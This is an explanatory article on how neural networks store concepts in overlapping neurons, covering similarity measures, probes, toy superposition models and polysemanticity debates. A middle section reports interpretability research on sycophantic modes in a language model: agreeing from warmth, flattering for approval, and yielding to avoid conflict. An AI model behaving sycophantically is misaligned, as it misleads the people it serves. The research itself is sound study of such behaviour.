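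In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sentiment and depression had an average overlap of 0.318. Political leaning had an overlap of 0.096 with sentiment and 0.108 with depression. The values varied between models, but sentiment and depression overlapped most in all 168 layers examined.

These numbers determine how much of one concept's subspace remains after we delete the other's. Deleting one subspace from a unit-length direction in the other removes the part of that direction that lies in the deleted subspace, so the average squared length that remains is 1 − Overlap(A, B). In Llama, deleting the sentiment directions leaves 68% of the squared length of the depression directions, while deleting the political directions leaves about 89%. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues derived these figures from the geometry. They did not delete one concept and test whether the model could still write or reason about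 the other.

Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would overlap by 20/4,096, or about 0.005, on average. Even the political pairs overlap about 20 times as much as that, possibly only because all the texts were short English sentences, many in the first person. The sentiment and depression sentences also share a subject. "I feel bad today" and "Nothing interests me" are both about feelings, while "I support student debt relief" is about policy.

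The team checked whether the directions represented more than the topic. They fitted 20 directions to opposing sentences and another 20 to neutral sentences on the same topics, then tested how much of the difference between positive and negative sentences on a new topic each set captured. For sentiment in Llama, the directions from opposing sentences captured 32% of the difference, and those from neutral sentences captured about 15%. So the directions represent something about sentiment, but this test doesn't show how much of the 0.318 would remain if the sentiment and depression sentences had less subject matter in common.

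Subspace overlap is an average, so different arrangements can have the same value. An overlap of 0.318 across 20 directions could mean that about six are identical and the rest are at right angles, or that all 20 are partly aligned. Principal angles distinguish these cases. To compute them, we find the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen, and so on, and measure the angle between each pair. Jain and colleagues used this method on 50-dimensional subspaces and found between 8 and 17 nearly shared directions, depending on which two characters they compared.

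The directions along which activations vary most are not necessarily the best for distinguishing concepts. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained classifiers to tell opposing sentences apart, a single direction based on the difference in means did better than the 20 directions of greatest variance in 25 of 30 comparisons. Two concepts can therefore overlap heavily in the directions that vary most and still differ clearly in one that varies less.

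### Comparing patterns of distances

Cosines and subspace overlap require both concepts to be in the same activation space. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed, can compare different spaces because it uses only the distances within each one. Researchers give two systems the same inputs and, for each system, list the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines RSA as the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which measures how closely their rankings of the pairs match.

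Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* be the two systems' activations for the same *n* inputs, after subtracting each column's average. Then *K*ˣ = *XX*ᵀ and *K*ʸ = *YY*ᵀ contain the dot products between inputs in each system, and

CKA = Tr(*K*ˣ*K*ʸ) / (‖*K*ˣ‖ ‖*K*ʸ‖)

Taking the trace, Tr, here means multiplying matching entries of the two tables and adding the results. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that RSA and CKA start from the same table of relations between inputs but discard different information, so they can disagree unless the two systems are nearly identical.

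RSA and CKA can miss the difference between two concepts. Suppose a network represents three degrees of anger at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), and three matching degrees of fear at (0, 5), (1, 5) and (3, 5). The distances between the anger points are the same as those between the corresponding fear points, so both measures equal 1 when we compare anger with fear. But the second coordinate is always 0 for anger and 5 for fear, so a readout can separate them perfectly.

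Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain CKA in terms of linear readouts. For any quantity we might want to predict from the inputs, we can find the best linear readout in each system (with a penalty on large weights) and compare the two sets of predictions. CKA is the average agreement over all such quantities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the score is an average, two systems could agree on almost everything and still differ on the one distinction a researcher cares about. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the readouts for that distinction directly.

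Raw scores also need a baseline because they are positive even for unrelated systems. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this baseline rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. If *m* dimensions all vary equally across *n* inputs, the expected CKA between two unrelated systems is roughly *m*/(*m* + *n*). With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.8. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) relates the baseline to the effective number of dimensions rather than to the network's width. With 50 effective dimensions and the same 1,000 inputs, the baseline is only about 0.05.

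Gröger and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any of these measures. They shuffle the inputs of one system so that its activations no longer match the other's, recalculate the score many times, and count the original score only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. A researcher who reports the best score from many pairs of layers must also take the best score from each shuffle, because the highest of many scores will be high even by chance. After this correction, much of the published evidence that different networks converge on the same overall geometry disappeared, although the same inputs were still close neighbours across networks.

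### Reading two concepts from overlapping directions

A small example shows why overlap need not prevent a network from separating two concepts. Suppose it represents concept A along the direction (1, 0) and concept B along (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one, and their cosine is 0.6. If A is present with strength *x* and B with strength *y*, the activation is

*a* = *x*(1, 0) + *y*(0.6, 0.8) = (*x* + 0.6*y*, 0.8*y*)

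Someone who measures A along its own direction gets *x* + 0.6*y*. An input that contains only B, at strength 1, would then seem to contain A at strength 0.6. The readout (1, −0.75) avoids this interference:

1(*x* + 0.6*y*) − 0.75(0.8*y*) = *x*

Similarly, the readout (0, 1.25) gives 1.25 × 0.8*y* = *y*. Each readout recovers one concept exactly because it is at right angles to the other concept's direction.

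However, these readouts are more sensitive to noise. If each entry of the activation has independent random errors of the same typical size, a readout multiplies the noise by the readout's length. Both readouts here have length 1.25, but they could have length 1 if the two concepts were at right angles. In general, when the cosine is *c*, the part of A's direction at right angles to B has length √(1 − *c*²). The readout must scale this part back up to full strength, which multiplies the noise by 1/√(1 − *c*²).

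The table shows how overlap affects the reliability of the readout, assuming that a concept has strength 0 or 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a later layer treats the concept as present if the readout exceeds 0.5.

| Cosine between the directions | Noise multiplied by | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 36% |

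The remaining part vanishes only when the cosine is exactly 1, and linear readouts can then recover only the total, *x* + *y*. With any smaller overlap, *x* and *y* can still be separated, but the readout is noisier. For the two most similar characters in Jain's study, with a cosine of 0.87, the noise would only double.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, regardless of angles. Without noise, the overlapping network in the example and a network that stores *x* and *y* at right angles are equivalent in this sense, because we can calculate either network's activation from the other's.

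### Shared words inflate overlap

Texts about two concepts often contain the same words, and a network may respond to those words rather than to the concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured this effect using words with several meanings. They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions: the same word with the same meaning, the same word with different meanings ("bank" for money and for rivers), different words with the same meaning, and different words with different meanings. In each condition, they measured the overlap between neuron activations at the words being compared.

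Across 407 words and nine language models, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest model, Llama-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa divided this gap by the difference between the conditions with the most and least overlap. This ratio is positive when the word matters more than the meaning and reaches 1 when the word accounts for all of that difference. It was 0.45 in Llama-2-70B. In GPT-2, a much smaller model, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as the network used context to determine the meaning.

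Some of this overlap is unavoidable in models that process text from left to right. At the word "bank" in "the bank of the river", such a model has no access to "river" yet and cannot determine which meaning applies. The ratio fell more steeply with depth in the two models that process the whole sentence at once.

A neuron that responds to both kinds of bank may therefore represent the word itself, much as the "John" neuron in Llama does. Both meanings really do share that word, so the overlap isn't evidence of a shortage of space or of conflation. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same pattern in sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word didn't distinguish its meanings, and a version with four times as many features did little better.

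Classifiers could still distinguish the meanings using other neurons in GPT-2. They identified the meaning 69% of the time from randomly chosen neurons, and 91% of the time from neurons selected for responding differently to the two meanings, though that selection itself makes a high score likely. From neurons selected for responding alike, they identified the meaning 42% of the time, but they identified the word about as well as they did from the other groups.

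The four-way design also works for other concepts. To compare lies with honest mistakes, a researcher could write "She said the shop was open, knowing it had closed" and "She said the shop was open, not knowing it had closed." These sentences share nearly all their words, but only the first describes a lie. The researcher would also need lies with no wording in common, such as one about a used car and one about a school report. If the representations of lies and mistakes overlap only when the wording matches, the overlap probably comes from the wording.

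### When distances show no separation

Other researchers use the distances between examples to test whether two concepts form separate groups. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, first tested two image classifiers and found that cats were closer to dogs than to cars. They then took two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, and averaged the final-layer activations over each text, using 100 texts per category. Their separability ratio divides the average distance between texts from different categories by the average distance between texts from the same category, so a ratio of 1 means no visible separation.

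For sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare, the ratios were 1.41 in GPT-OSS and 1.49 in BERT. For information security and the theory of computation, they were 1.36 and 1.51. For hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election, the ratio was 1.01 in both models. Ponde and colleagues also compared how the activations for the two kinds of tweet spread around their averages. The difference in spread was barely distinguishable from chance in GPT-OSS and not distinguishable in BERT.

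A ratio near 1 is compatible with almost perfect separation, so it does not establish the collapse of the distinction that they describe. Suppose the texts in each category vary independently along *m* directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the averages of the two categories are a distance *δ* apart. For vectors of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to squared distance. The average squared distance is 2*m* within a category and 2*m* + *δ*² between categories, so the ratio is 1 + *δ*²/(2*m*).

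The ratio is 1.0125 both with 1,000 directions and *δ* = 5 and with 20 directions and *δ* = 0.71, but a threshold along the line between the averages would classify more than 99% of texts correctly in the first case and only 64% in the second. When the categories differ in only one of many directions, the other directions can hide that difference in the ratio. Ponde and colleagues did not train a probe on the tweets, and acknowledge that classification may still be possible.

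High ratios are also ambiguous. "Brevity is the soul of wit" and a definition of time complexity differ in period, grammar and vocabulary as well as subject, so a high ratio could reflect any of these differences. The comparison would be better evidence about concepts if the computer science sentences were in Elizabethan verse, or if the Shakespeare category consisted of modern summaries.

### Training a probe on dissociating cases

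A probe tests directly whether a difference can be read out of a model's activations. Researchers save the activations at a chosen layer and token on labelled inputs, then fit the probe, commonly by logistic regression. This method estimates the probability that a concept is present as 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)), where *a* is the activation vector, and chooses the weights *w* and constant *b* that make the correct labels as probable as possible. Researchers then test the probe on new inputs.

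What a probe detects depends on its training examples. If every car in the training pictures is on a road, a probe for cars can succeed by detecting roads. The training set for two concepts should therefore include inputs with only the first, only the second, both and neither. A probe trained only on inputs with exactly one of the concepts can learn to detect which is stronger, but may fail when both are present. Similarly, a probe for truth may learn to detect what people commonly believe if its training statements don't separate truth from common belief.

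The test inputs should also differ from the training inputs in topic and wording. If versions of the same story appear in both sets, the probe can score well by recognising the story.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. When activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels, even if they are random. Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise. In one kind, researchers give each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and train the same sort of probe to predict it. If the probe does almost as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, it succeeds mainly by memorising words.

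Training a classifier on the text alone also helps, because the distinction may be obvious from the wording. If it is, a successful probe shows only that the network has kept some trace of the words. Probing the first layer's activations, or those of an untrained network with the same architecture, provides a similar check.

A probe's failure needs to be interpreted as carefully as its success. Suppose a network represents one concept by setting two neurons to (0, 0) or (1, 1), and another by setting them to (0, 1) or (1, 0). No linear probe can separate the concepts, but a later layer could do so by checking whether the two neurons have the same value. A more flexible probe would find the difference. But if the probe is flexible enough, it may learn the distinction from traces of the raw text, and its success then reveals little about the network.

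### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain and colleagues' sycophancy study shows why these controls matter. They described three sycophantic characters, one who agrees out of warmth, one who flatters to win approval, and one who gives in to avoid conflict, and added a neutral character. They paired each description with 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has unspoken doubts about her treatment. Linear probes on Gemma's activations at the end of the prompt identified the character with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward, the earliest layer they examined.

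The replies were harder to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, read only the text of each reply and chose among five characters, the fifth of whom resisted social pressure. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the flatterer in 72% of cases but the conflict-avoider in only 19%, usually mistaking the latter for the warm character. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 57.5%.

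The team concludes that the modes are distinct inside the model even though they produce similar behaviour. But the gap between 100% for the probes and 57.8% for the judges doesn't measure how much more the model represents than it expresses, because the probes and the judges worked from different material. Each character had one fixed description, which was part of every prompt the probes used, so a program that searched the prompts for a phrase from each description would also score 100%. The probes also learned from labelled examples, while the judges had only instructions.

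Jain and colleagues also wrote 80 new scenarios without character descriptions, 20 for each of the three modes and 20 neutral ones, so that only the situation created the pressure. New probes distinguished the three modes with 97% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. The team then shuffled the labels 2,000 times, and no shuffle produced a score as high, which rules out luck and simple memorisation.

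Differences in the scenarios' wording could explain the separation. The warmth scenarios featured a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the flattery scenarios offered status or promotion, and the conflict-avoidance scenarios featured someone hostile. A probe could detect that hostility without detecting anything about why the model would agree. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text, but they don't report training a classifier on the scenarios' wording.

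Their best evidence comes from applying the original probes, trained on the character descriptions, to the new scenarios. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance until the team adjusted each set of activations to have the same average and spread, then rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. Some of what the probes detected must therefore be common to the descriptions and the scenarios. That could be a mode of sycophancy, or a theme such as hostility, since the conflict-avoider's description also mentions backlash and disapproval.

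A stronger test would vary the situation and the motive independently, so that a model facing a hostile person sometimes agrees out of warmth and sometimes out of fear. It would describe each motive in many different wordings and hold some out for testing. If the probe still identified the motive where a classifier trained on the text could not, wording would no longer plausibly explain the probe's success.

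### Why a readable difference may be unused

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a difference is available to the model. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers use linear readouts because the next layer could easily extract the same information, but that layer may not use it, as with the ink on Yetman's map of Toronto. Similarity measures can't show whether it does either. *The Geometry of Updates* proves that RSA and related measures depend only on the representations, not on what later layers do with them.

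Jain and colleagues tested for use by deleting the 32 leading directions for each mode at the last token of the prompt. They measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next token, on a scale where 0 is the effect of deleting random directions and 1 is the effect of wiping out the layer's whole output. At layer 18, where the modes were most clearly separated, the scores were at most 0.0025. The highest score at any layer was 0.063. (Adding a few of the directions to a neutral run did shift the model's behaviour for some modes.)

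One likely reason for the low scores is that the character description was still present at earlier tokens, so later layers could retrieve it from there. A separate check supports this. After the team removed just ten leading directions at layer 18, a new probe identified the modes only 29% to 41% of the time, close to chance for three modes. The removal seems to have erased most of the difference at that token, yet the model's next word hardly changed.

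The test may also underestimate how much the model uses these directions. Removing a layer's whole output does so much damage that even an important set of directions could score low by comparison. The test also measured only the first token of the reply, where the characters have little chance to differ. In the example with the doctor, all three sycophantic characters begin by thanking him for his kindness, so any difference in motive would have to appear later.

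## How one set of neurons can store two concepts and keep them apart

Researchers who study a language model don't know in advance which features it stores. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by building a toy model, a tiny network whose features they chose. They could then see which features shared a direction and whether the network could still recover each one.

### The toy model

The input is a list of *n* numbers, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), each giving the strength of one feature. The network has to compress them into a shorter list of *m* numbers, *h*, and then reconstruct the original:

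*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ reads each feature along its own direction, *b* adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU sets negative readings to zero. In the training data, each feature is absent with some probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with a larger penalty for errors on more important features.

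In one experiment, the network had to store 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however rare they were.

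The ReLU makes the difference because it can remove interference. It deletes any negative false readings for absent features, and a slightly negative *b* deletes small positive ones too. Serious errors then arise mainly when several features are present at once, which seldom happens if each is rare. (How often large trained networks store features this way is a separate question, although Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, consider the evidence ample.)

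### Two features in one number

The smallest case has two features and one hidden neuron, which in this model can take negative values. Suppose *W* = [1, −1] and *b* = 0. The network stores *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, then outputs ReLU(*h*) for the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) for the second. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.7, *h* is 0.7 and the output is (0.7, 0). If only the second is present, with the same strength, *h* is −0.7 and the output is (0, 0.7). In both cases, the sign of *h* shows which feature is present, and the absolute value of *h* is that feature's strength.

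When both features are present, they offset each other. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.4 give *h* = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0), which omits the second feature and understates the first. If the strengths are equal, *h* is zero and neither feature appears in the output.

If two features each occur independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one input in 10,000. At least one of them occurs in 1.99% of inputs, so both are present in about 0.5% of the inputs that contain either.

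Now suppose *W* = [1, 1], so that *h* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Either feature alone, at strength 0.7, gives *h* = 0.7. No later computation that has only this number can determine which feature produced it. The table shows the stored number for features of strength 1.

| Features present | *h* when *W* = [1, −1] | *h* when *W* = [1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | −1 | 1 |
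| Both | 0 | 2 |

In both networks, the two features share one neuron completely. The [1, −1] network can't distinguish "both" from "neither". The [1, 1] network conflates the two features, because it can't distinguish "first only" from "second only", the cases where one feature is present without the other. Subspace overlap squares the products between directions, so it equals 1 for both networks. The cosine distinguishes the networks because it is −1 for the first and 1 for the second.

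Linear measurements can also understate how well the [1, −1] network separates the two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case where each feature is either present or absent. The best linear prediction of either feature from *h* explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 99% of it when each feature occurs in 1% of inputs. A probe that applies a threshold to *h* would also identify the features correctly on nearly every input.

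The [1, −1] code works only for strengths that are never negative. The code from the online discussion, which uses a large offset *μ*, also handles negative strengths but needs a more complicated readout.

A single number can even store the strengths of both features. Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that rounds the first strength down and uses the remaining decimal places for the second. With one decimal place for the first, strengths of 0.73 and 0.4 become 0.74, where the 7 means the first strength is roughly 0.7 and the 4 means the second is 0.4. But an error of 0.01 in the stored number changes the second strength by 0.1, and the network would need very steep functions to write and read the code. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use such codes widely.

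### Why training sometimes merges two features

Training can lead to either arrangement, depending on how often the features occur together. Suppose two equally important features each occur independently with probability *p*, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network has one dimension and no constant *b*. The network could store one feature and drop the other, store both in opposite directions, or merge them. The best way to merge them uses *W* = [1/√2, 1/√2], which makes both outputs equal to the average of the two strengths. The table gives the average squared error, summed over both features.

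| Arrangement | Error | When *p* = 1% | When *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | *p*/3 | 0.0033 | 0.30 |
| Opposite directions, [1, −1] | *p*²/3 | 0.00003 | 0.27 |
| Merged, [1/√2, 1/√2] | *p*/3 − *p*²/4 | 0.0033 | 0.10 |

For rare features, opposite directions reduce the error about a hundredfold. Merging is the best of the three when each feature occurs in more than about 57% of inputs, because both are then often present and their average is a reasonable guess for each. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who replicated some of the toy-model experiments, solved this case exactly and found such a "confused feature" solution when both features were common and important.

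McGrath's calculation also leaves out *b*. With *b* included, the network could do equally well by storing one feature and always outputting the average strength of the other, so merging independent features has no clear advantage.

A network can merge correlated features into a single direction. If two features always appear together, with independent strengths, merging them produces a quarter of the error that storing them in opposite directions does, however rare the pair is. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three such pairs. When the pairs were very rare, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. When the pairs were more common, the two directions in each pair moved together until the network stored only their combined strength.

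A network that is short of space can therefore conflate two features, or it can store them with an overlap that it can undo. As with cars and roads, the conflation shows only when one feature appears without the other.

### Interference among several features

A network can store three features in two dimensions by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 0.8, the readings along the three directions are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, and the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If two features are present at strength 0.8, the readings are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8, so the network identifies the right pair but at half strength. A better readout could recover the full strengths, because no other combination of one or two features produces the same state. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel out. Shi and colleagues point out that no readout can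 then distinguish this input from an empty one.

Interference can also make a network detect something that isn't there. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network that interprets "dog" and "heart" together as "apple". This can happen when five features share two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. The toy model produced this arrangement when each feature was present in 5% of inputs. Suppose the direction for "apple" lies between those for "dog" and "heart", 72 degrees from each. A dog and a heart, each of strength 1, then give readings of 0.19 for dog, 0.19 for heart and 0.62 for apple. The network adds a constant of −0.31 to suppress false readings from single features, and this removes the dog and heart readings and leaves only the apple. No readout could distinguish this case from an apple of strength 0.62, because both produce exactly the same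 state.

### Composition and superposition

Two concepts can also share neurons because they have a part in common. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this composition and contrasts it with superposition, using an example from Thorpe (1989). In the example, a network represents four shapes in four colours, using neurons that are either on or off. It could use 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. It could use eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a red square by turning on "red" and "square". Or it could use four and give each coloured shape its own pattern across them, since four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

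The eight-neuron code uses composition. A red square and a blue square share the "square" neuron, and the colour neurons keep them apart. Anything a later layer learns about squares can apply to squares of every colour. The four-neuron code uses superposition, so a red square and a green circle may share neurons even though they differ in both colour and shape. A single later neuron usually can't pick out everything red in this code.

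The two strategies use the same limited set of patterns. A set of *m* on-off neurons has 2*ᵐ* patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2*ⁿ* patterns, so *n* can't exceed *m*. If only one item appears at a time, the same neurons can store up to 2*ᵐ* items, but storing that many leaves no patterns for combinations. Networks can mix the strategies because many combinations never occur. For example, a single-coloured shape is never both red and green, so colours can share neurons with one another, as can shapes, while any colour can still combine with any shape.

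Composition can also fail when two objects appear together. If a network has one neuron each for red, blue, triangle and square, a red triangle beside a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue triangle beside a red square. The activations still distinguish red from blue and triangles from squares, but they don't indicate which colour belongs to which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and using more neurons for each colour and shape would not solve it.

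### From storing features to computing with them

A useful network also has to calculate new features from the ones it stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), each feature would normally take two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features separately. When the features were sparse enough, each neuron helped compute several features, and the network approximated the absolute values of more than 40 features.

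In a smaller version, neurons limit the interference by counteracting false signals. One neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If only A is present, with strength 1, the neuron's activation is 2. This correctly adds 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's. A second neuron counteracts the false signal by pushing B's output below zero when A is present, and the ReLU then sets that output to zero. As a result, the network may miss B when both features are present.

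Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that detects when any two of many features are present together. Each neuron takes input from a random selection of features and becomes active only if at least two of them are present. To check for features A and B, a readout averages the neurons that take input from both. Suppose each neuron takes input from a tenth of the features. If only A and B are present, the average is 1. If only A and C are present, about a tenth of these neurons respond, so the average is about 0.1. But if A is present with eight other features, none of them B, the average rises to about 0.8, and a readout with a threshold of 0.5 wrongly detects the pair.

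A network needs to be much wider to compute new features than to store existing ones. If only a few features are active at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that the width of a network with fixed depth and limited precision must grow at least in proportion to √(*N* log *N*) for it to be able to compute new features from any *N* chosen pairs of stored ones.

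These constructions show what is possible, but training may not produce them. An early experiment seemed to show a network with 50 neurons computing the ReLU of 100 features. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of features in the task, and disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing. With the usual squared errors, the network computed only half the features. When they instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well.

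In that network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons for another, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network uses the shared code and keeps the features distinct, at least in a task this simple.

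A network can also succeed at a computation by discarding the difference between two concepts. In another small experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise the full names of eight athletes. Some of its neurons gave each first name a score and the matching surname the opposite score, such as +1 for "Babe" and −1 for "Ruth", or +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning". The two scores add up to zero only when the names match. These neurons can therefore reject "Peyton Ruth", but they give the same result for Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning. That is enough to recognise a famous name, but a later layer that identifies the athlete has to use information from elsewhere.

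### When rare combinations become common

Storing two features in the same neurons depends on the features rarely occurring together, and this can change after training. Suppose the two features in the [1, −1] network still occur in 1% of inputs each, but each now appears in half of the inputs that contain the other. Both are then present in 0.5% of inputs and at least one in 1.5%, so they collide in a third of the inputs that contain either feature, compared with 0.5% of such inputs before.

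Such failures are hard to find in the training data because of how networks arrange features. In the toy model, features that often occurred together got directions at right angles when there was room, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposing directions. This keeps errors low during training, but the features most likely to interfere with each other are also the ones that appear together least often in the data.

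If *k* features are active in *d* dimensions, the interference in a single reading is typically about √(*k*/*d*), or 0.1 for ten features in 1,000 dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that use random directions to compute many outputs from the same stored features. It proves that, in rare cases, one unusually large false reading can cause many errors at once because it affects every output that uses it. Such a network can be completely correct almost all the time and still have a high average number of errors.

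An attacker can search for these weaknesses. Elhage and colleagues changed the toy model's inputs by at most a tenth of the average input's length, choosing changes that exploited overlapping directions. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks. Researchers don't yet know how much of larger networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

Interference is arguably a form of conflation. If a network misses dogs whenever a car is present, its ability to recognise dogs in images without cars is of little use to someone searching street scenes for them. Its errors also resemble those of Fred, who did well with single facts about his ants but made mistakes when he combined them.

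But Fred could not tell which ant any single fact was about, whereas the [1, −1] network identifies the feature correctly whenever only one is present. It keeps the two features separate but can lose them when they occur together. Calling both problems conflation would also obscure the fact that they need different tests. Inputs with only one of the two concepts reveal conflation, but interference between the concepts appears only when both are present. Testing only inputs with both could miss conflation, because a network that has merged two features may still reconstruct them perfectly when they are equally strong.

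The pentagon is a harder case. The network recognises a dog, a heart and an apple when each appears alone, so it doesn't conflate any two of them. But it conflates the combination of a dog and a heart with a weak apple, because the two inputs produce the same state and nothing later in the network can separate them.

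## Finding out why two concepts share neurons in a trained network

In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues chose the features, so they could see why two of them shared a direction. Researchers who study a trained network have to infer the reason. For a long time, the leading explanation was that the network had run out of neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this is mostly wrong and that neurons usually group things that are related. Over the next two months, other researchers tested or disputed the claim.

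### A car among the dog neurons

The dispute begins with a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into later neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons to save space. A car would activate many dog neurons at once, and a later neuron could detect that combination and recover the car feature.

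Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination. Like the ink on Yetman's map of Toronto, a trace that nothing uses plays no part in what the network does, so this circuit is not an example of storage. Cammarata attributes the circuit to ordinary generalization and composition, and knows of no other published circuit in which a network stores one concept among unrelated neurons. This doesn't show that such storage never happens, but the field had treated this circuit as a standard example of it.

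To check a case like this, a researcher has to find the readout, and a large weight between two components alone does not establish one. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a language model's features have to interact through a residual stream with relatively few dimensions. Two features that are never active together can therefore end up with a strong connection that does nothing useful. The researcher also has to confirm that both components are active on the same inputs and that the connection affects the output.

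### Retraining the network at different sizes

The last layer of InceptionV1 was once the best evidence that networks mix concepts arbitrarily, because researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, a network of the same size trained on the same pictures should have the same problem. Cammarata kept the size and training data but changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, and reported that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

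Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while in larger ones, several neurons each cover specific cars. A network that packed concepts arbitrarily would instead combine cars with unrelated things when it had too few neurons.

The weak point is the judgement that a neuron's inputs are related. People are good at finding a common theme after the fact, and Cammarata's view of the cat-and-car neuron changed from no common property to a shared V shape. As a control, researchers could mix the strongest inputs of several neurons into artificial sets, then ask raters who don't know which sets are real to look for a theme in each. If the raters found themes in most of the artificial sets too, a high score for real neurons would be weak evidence that their inputs are related. Researchers could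 test the V shape more directly by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

### How a neuron comes to cover several things

Two concepts usually come to share a neuron through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

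A researcher who saw a neuron only after training, and found that it responded to "Riyadh" and to "do it yourself", would probably call it polysemantic. Someone who had saved copies of the network during training could see what connected the two. Cammarata tracked neurons this way in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, choosing the ones that were hardest to interpret, and reports that they too spread into neighbouring concepts.

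The example also shows a limit on what we can infer from generalization. Each step in the chain connects two related things, but the first and last may have almost nothing in common. A neuron that responds to both "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" gives no reason to think that the model treats a Saudi city and home repairs as similar, let alone confuses them.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B and is a count of poles rather than neurons. In this kind of model, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which stays near zero unless the context opens it, and a second number, which can be positive or negative. Each neuron has two poles, adding its fixed vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and the opposite vector when it is negative.

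Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and the remaining 2–4% were still unexplained after the audits. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

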